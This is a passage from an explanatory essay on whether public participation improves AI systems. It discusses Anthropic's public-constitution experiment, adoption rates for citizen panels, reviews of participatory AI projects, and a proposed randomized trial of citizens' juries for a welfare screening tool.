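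This experiment gives better evidence than the others of what would have happened without the public's input, because the two models had the same data, settings and number of training steps. The wording of the constitution almost certainly made the difference. But that doesn't show that the public's involvement was necessary. Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing a few more principles about impartiality and disability themselves. To test this, researchers would need to train another model on principles from experts they had asked to reduce bias.

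The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the nine better scores are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be. Compared with Claude Instant 1.2, Anthropic's existing product, the public model was less biased in only six of the nine categories. It also refused to give political opinions more often. If it answered "I don't know" more often in general, that would improve its score on BBQ, where this is the right answer. A welfare tool can't avoid a decision that way, because the office has to choose somebody to investigate.

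The exercise was also an online vote rather than a jury. Participants heard no witnesses and didn't discuss anything, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views. Participants also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflicted, and the researchers left that to the model.

The work had a small effect on a real product. According to the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the company took a principle about respecting disability rights from this research and added it to those models' constitution. It did not adopt the whole public constitution, and in January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. *C3AI* (2025), which proposes a way to write and evaluate constitutions, observed that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained on them obey particular principles.

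### How often authorities adopt recommendations

There have been too few panels on AI to calculate a meaningful adoption rate, but there are figures for citizen panels in general. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), the OECD collected nearly 300 cases and found information on adoption for 55 of them. Public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those cases, all of the recommendations in 36%, and none in 11%.

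These figures probably overstate the panels' influence. An authority that has carried out its panel's recommendations has good reason to publicise this, while one that shelved the report does not. The 76% represents 42 cases. From these data, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15%, if all the other panels failed, to about 95%, if they all succeeded.

A systematic review of health policy is less encouraging. *The use of citizens' juries in health policy decision-making* (Street et al., 2014) found 37 papers describing 66 juries, and very few of the verdicts had even been put before a decision-making body. This is compatible with the OECD's result because the OECD counted only panels that a public authority had commissioned, while researchers often organise health juries without any authority having agreed to consider the verdict. Someone deciding how much weight to give a jury should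 therefore check who commissioned it.

Adoption also depends on what the panel asks for. Font, Smith and colleagues traced 571 proposals from public participation in Spanish towns and cities for *Cherry-picking participation* (2018). Authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if it already had support within the local government. A high adoption rate may therefore mean only that a panel recommended what officials already wanted. For the welfare tool, officials would probably agree to write clearer letters but would be much less likely to stop scoring claimants.

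An adoption rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. An office that accepts nine minor suggestions and rejects the one about stopping payments has a rate of 90%.

### What participants in AI projects get to decide

Delgado and colleagues looked for influence at an earlier stage by asking what participants had the power to change. They reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them.

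| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model, such as its data features or thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Members of the community took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

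The interface matters because a confusing screen can hide an appeal button. But the choice between equal false positive rates and equal precision is made through the model and its thresholds, and participants had no say in these in nine out of ten projects. Project leaders also chose who took part in 74 of the 80 projects.

The zero in the last row partly results from how the researchers chose the papers. A project that dropped AI after talking to the people affected would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. The review also covers only published research up to 2023, so it can't show what companies do privately or whether practice has improved since then.

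The interviews help explain the pattern. Researchers wanted to give people more power but lacked the time, money or support from managers. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing. That may be true, unless the organisation then tells the public that the people affected helped design the system.

Public bodies can also leave citizens out of decisions about fairness. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. It found that citizens were absent from these decisions at every stage. Developers often filled the gap by acting as policy advisers too, sometimes without knowing enough about the field. The study concentrated on communication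 inside organisations, so it may have missed some outside consultation. Still, it suggests that without a panel, developers usually make choices about fairness that nobody else notices.

### A trial that would answer the question

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared similar design teams with and without a citizen panel. The experiment on teams redesigning a toothbrush varied only the facilitator's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues compared constitutions rather than ways of involving people. Such a trial is possible, though, and welfare offices would be a good place to run it.

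The researchers would start with offices that were all about to adopt the same screening tool, and assign each one by lottery to one of three conditions:

- **Usual practice:** the office and its vendor set up the tool as they normally would.
- **Expert review:** outside specialists examine the tool, with the same budget and timetable as a jury.
- **Citizens' jury:** a jury with reserved seats for claimants examines the tool, and the office replies to each recommendation.

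The expert review serves as a comparison because a jury also brings a deadline, a budget and attention from senior managers, any of which might improve a design. If offices with juries did better than offices following their usual practice, but no better than offices with an expert review, the extra scrutiny would probably explain the improvement.

The trial would have to be large, because each office counts as one case however many applications it handles. Suppose 30% of offices would make a substantial change to the tool anyway, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of offices in each condition is about

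(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 39

With 40 offices in each condition, the trial would need 120 offices and 40 juries. At the illustrative rate of £15 an hour, jurors' fees alone would total about £260,000 to £580,000. Many countries don't have 120 offices buying the same tool.

A laboratory version would be easier to organise. The researchers could give 120 small design teams the same past applications and ask each to choose the tool's data, its threshold and the letter to applicants. They could then run every design on applications the teams hadn't seen. Each of the 40 teams in the jury condition would need its own jury, because one persuasive juror on a shared jury could affect every result. This version could show whether juries change designs, but not whether claimants end up better off.

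Researchers could build on Huang and colleagues' experiment with language models by collecting separate sets of principles from company staff, outside experts, an online vote and several juries. They could then train more than one model on each set and have testers compare the models without knowing which was which.

In the full trial, the researchers would follow each office for a year and count the blameless people investigated, the cases missed, the payments stopped and the successful appeals for every group of applicants. Each office would also need a random check of unflagged applications. The people judging whether a case merited investigation shouldn't know whether the tool had flagged it or whether the office had held a jury.

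The hardest part would be deciding what counts as an improvement. If the researchers measured success by equal false positive rates, a jury that had preferred equal precision would look like a failure even if the office had done what the jury asked. They should publish all the counts and report separately whether each office delivered what its jury wanted. They could also show the results to a new group of claimants, without saying which offices had held juries, and ask which office they would rather apply to.
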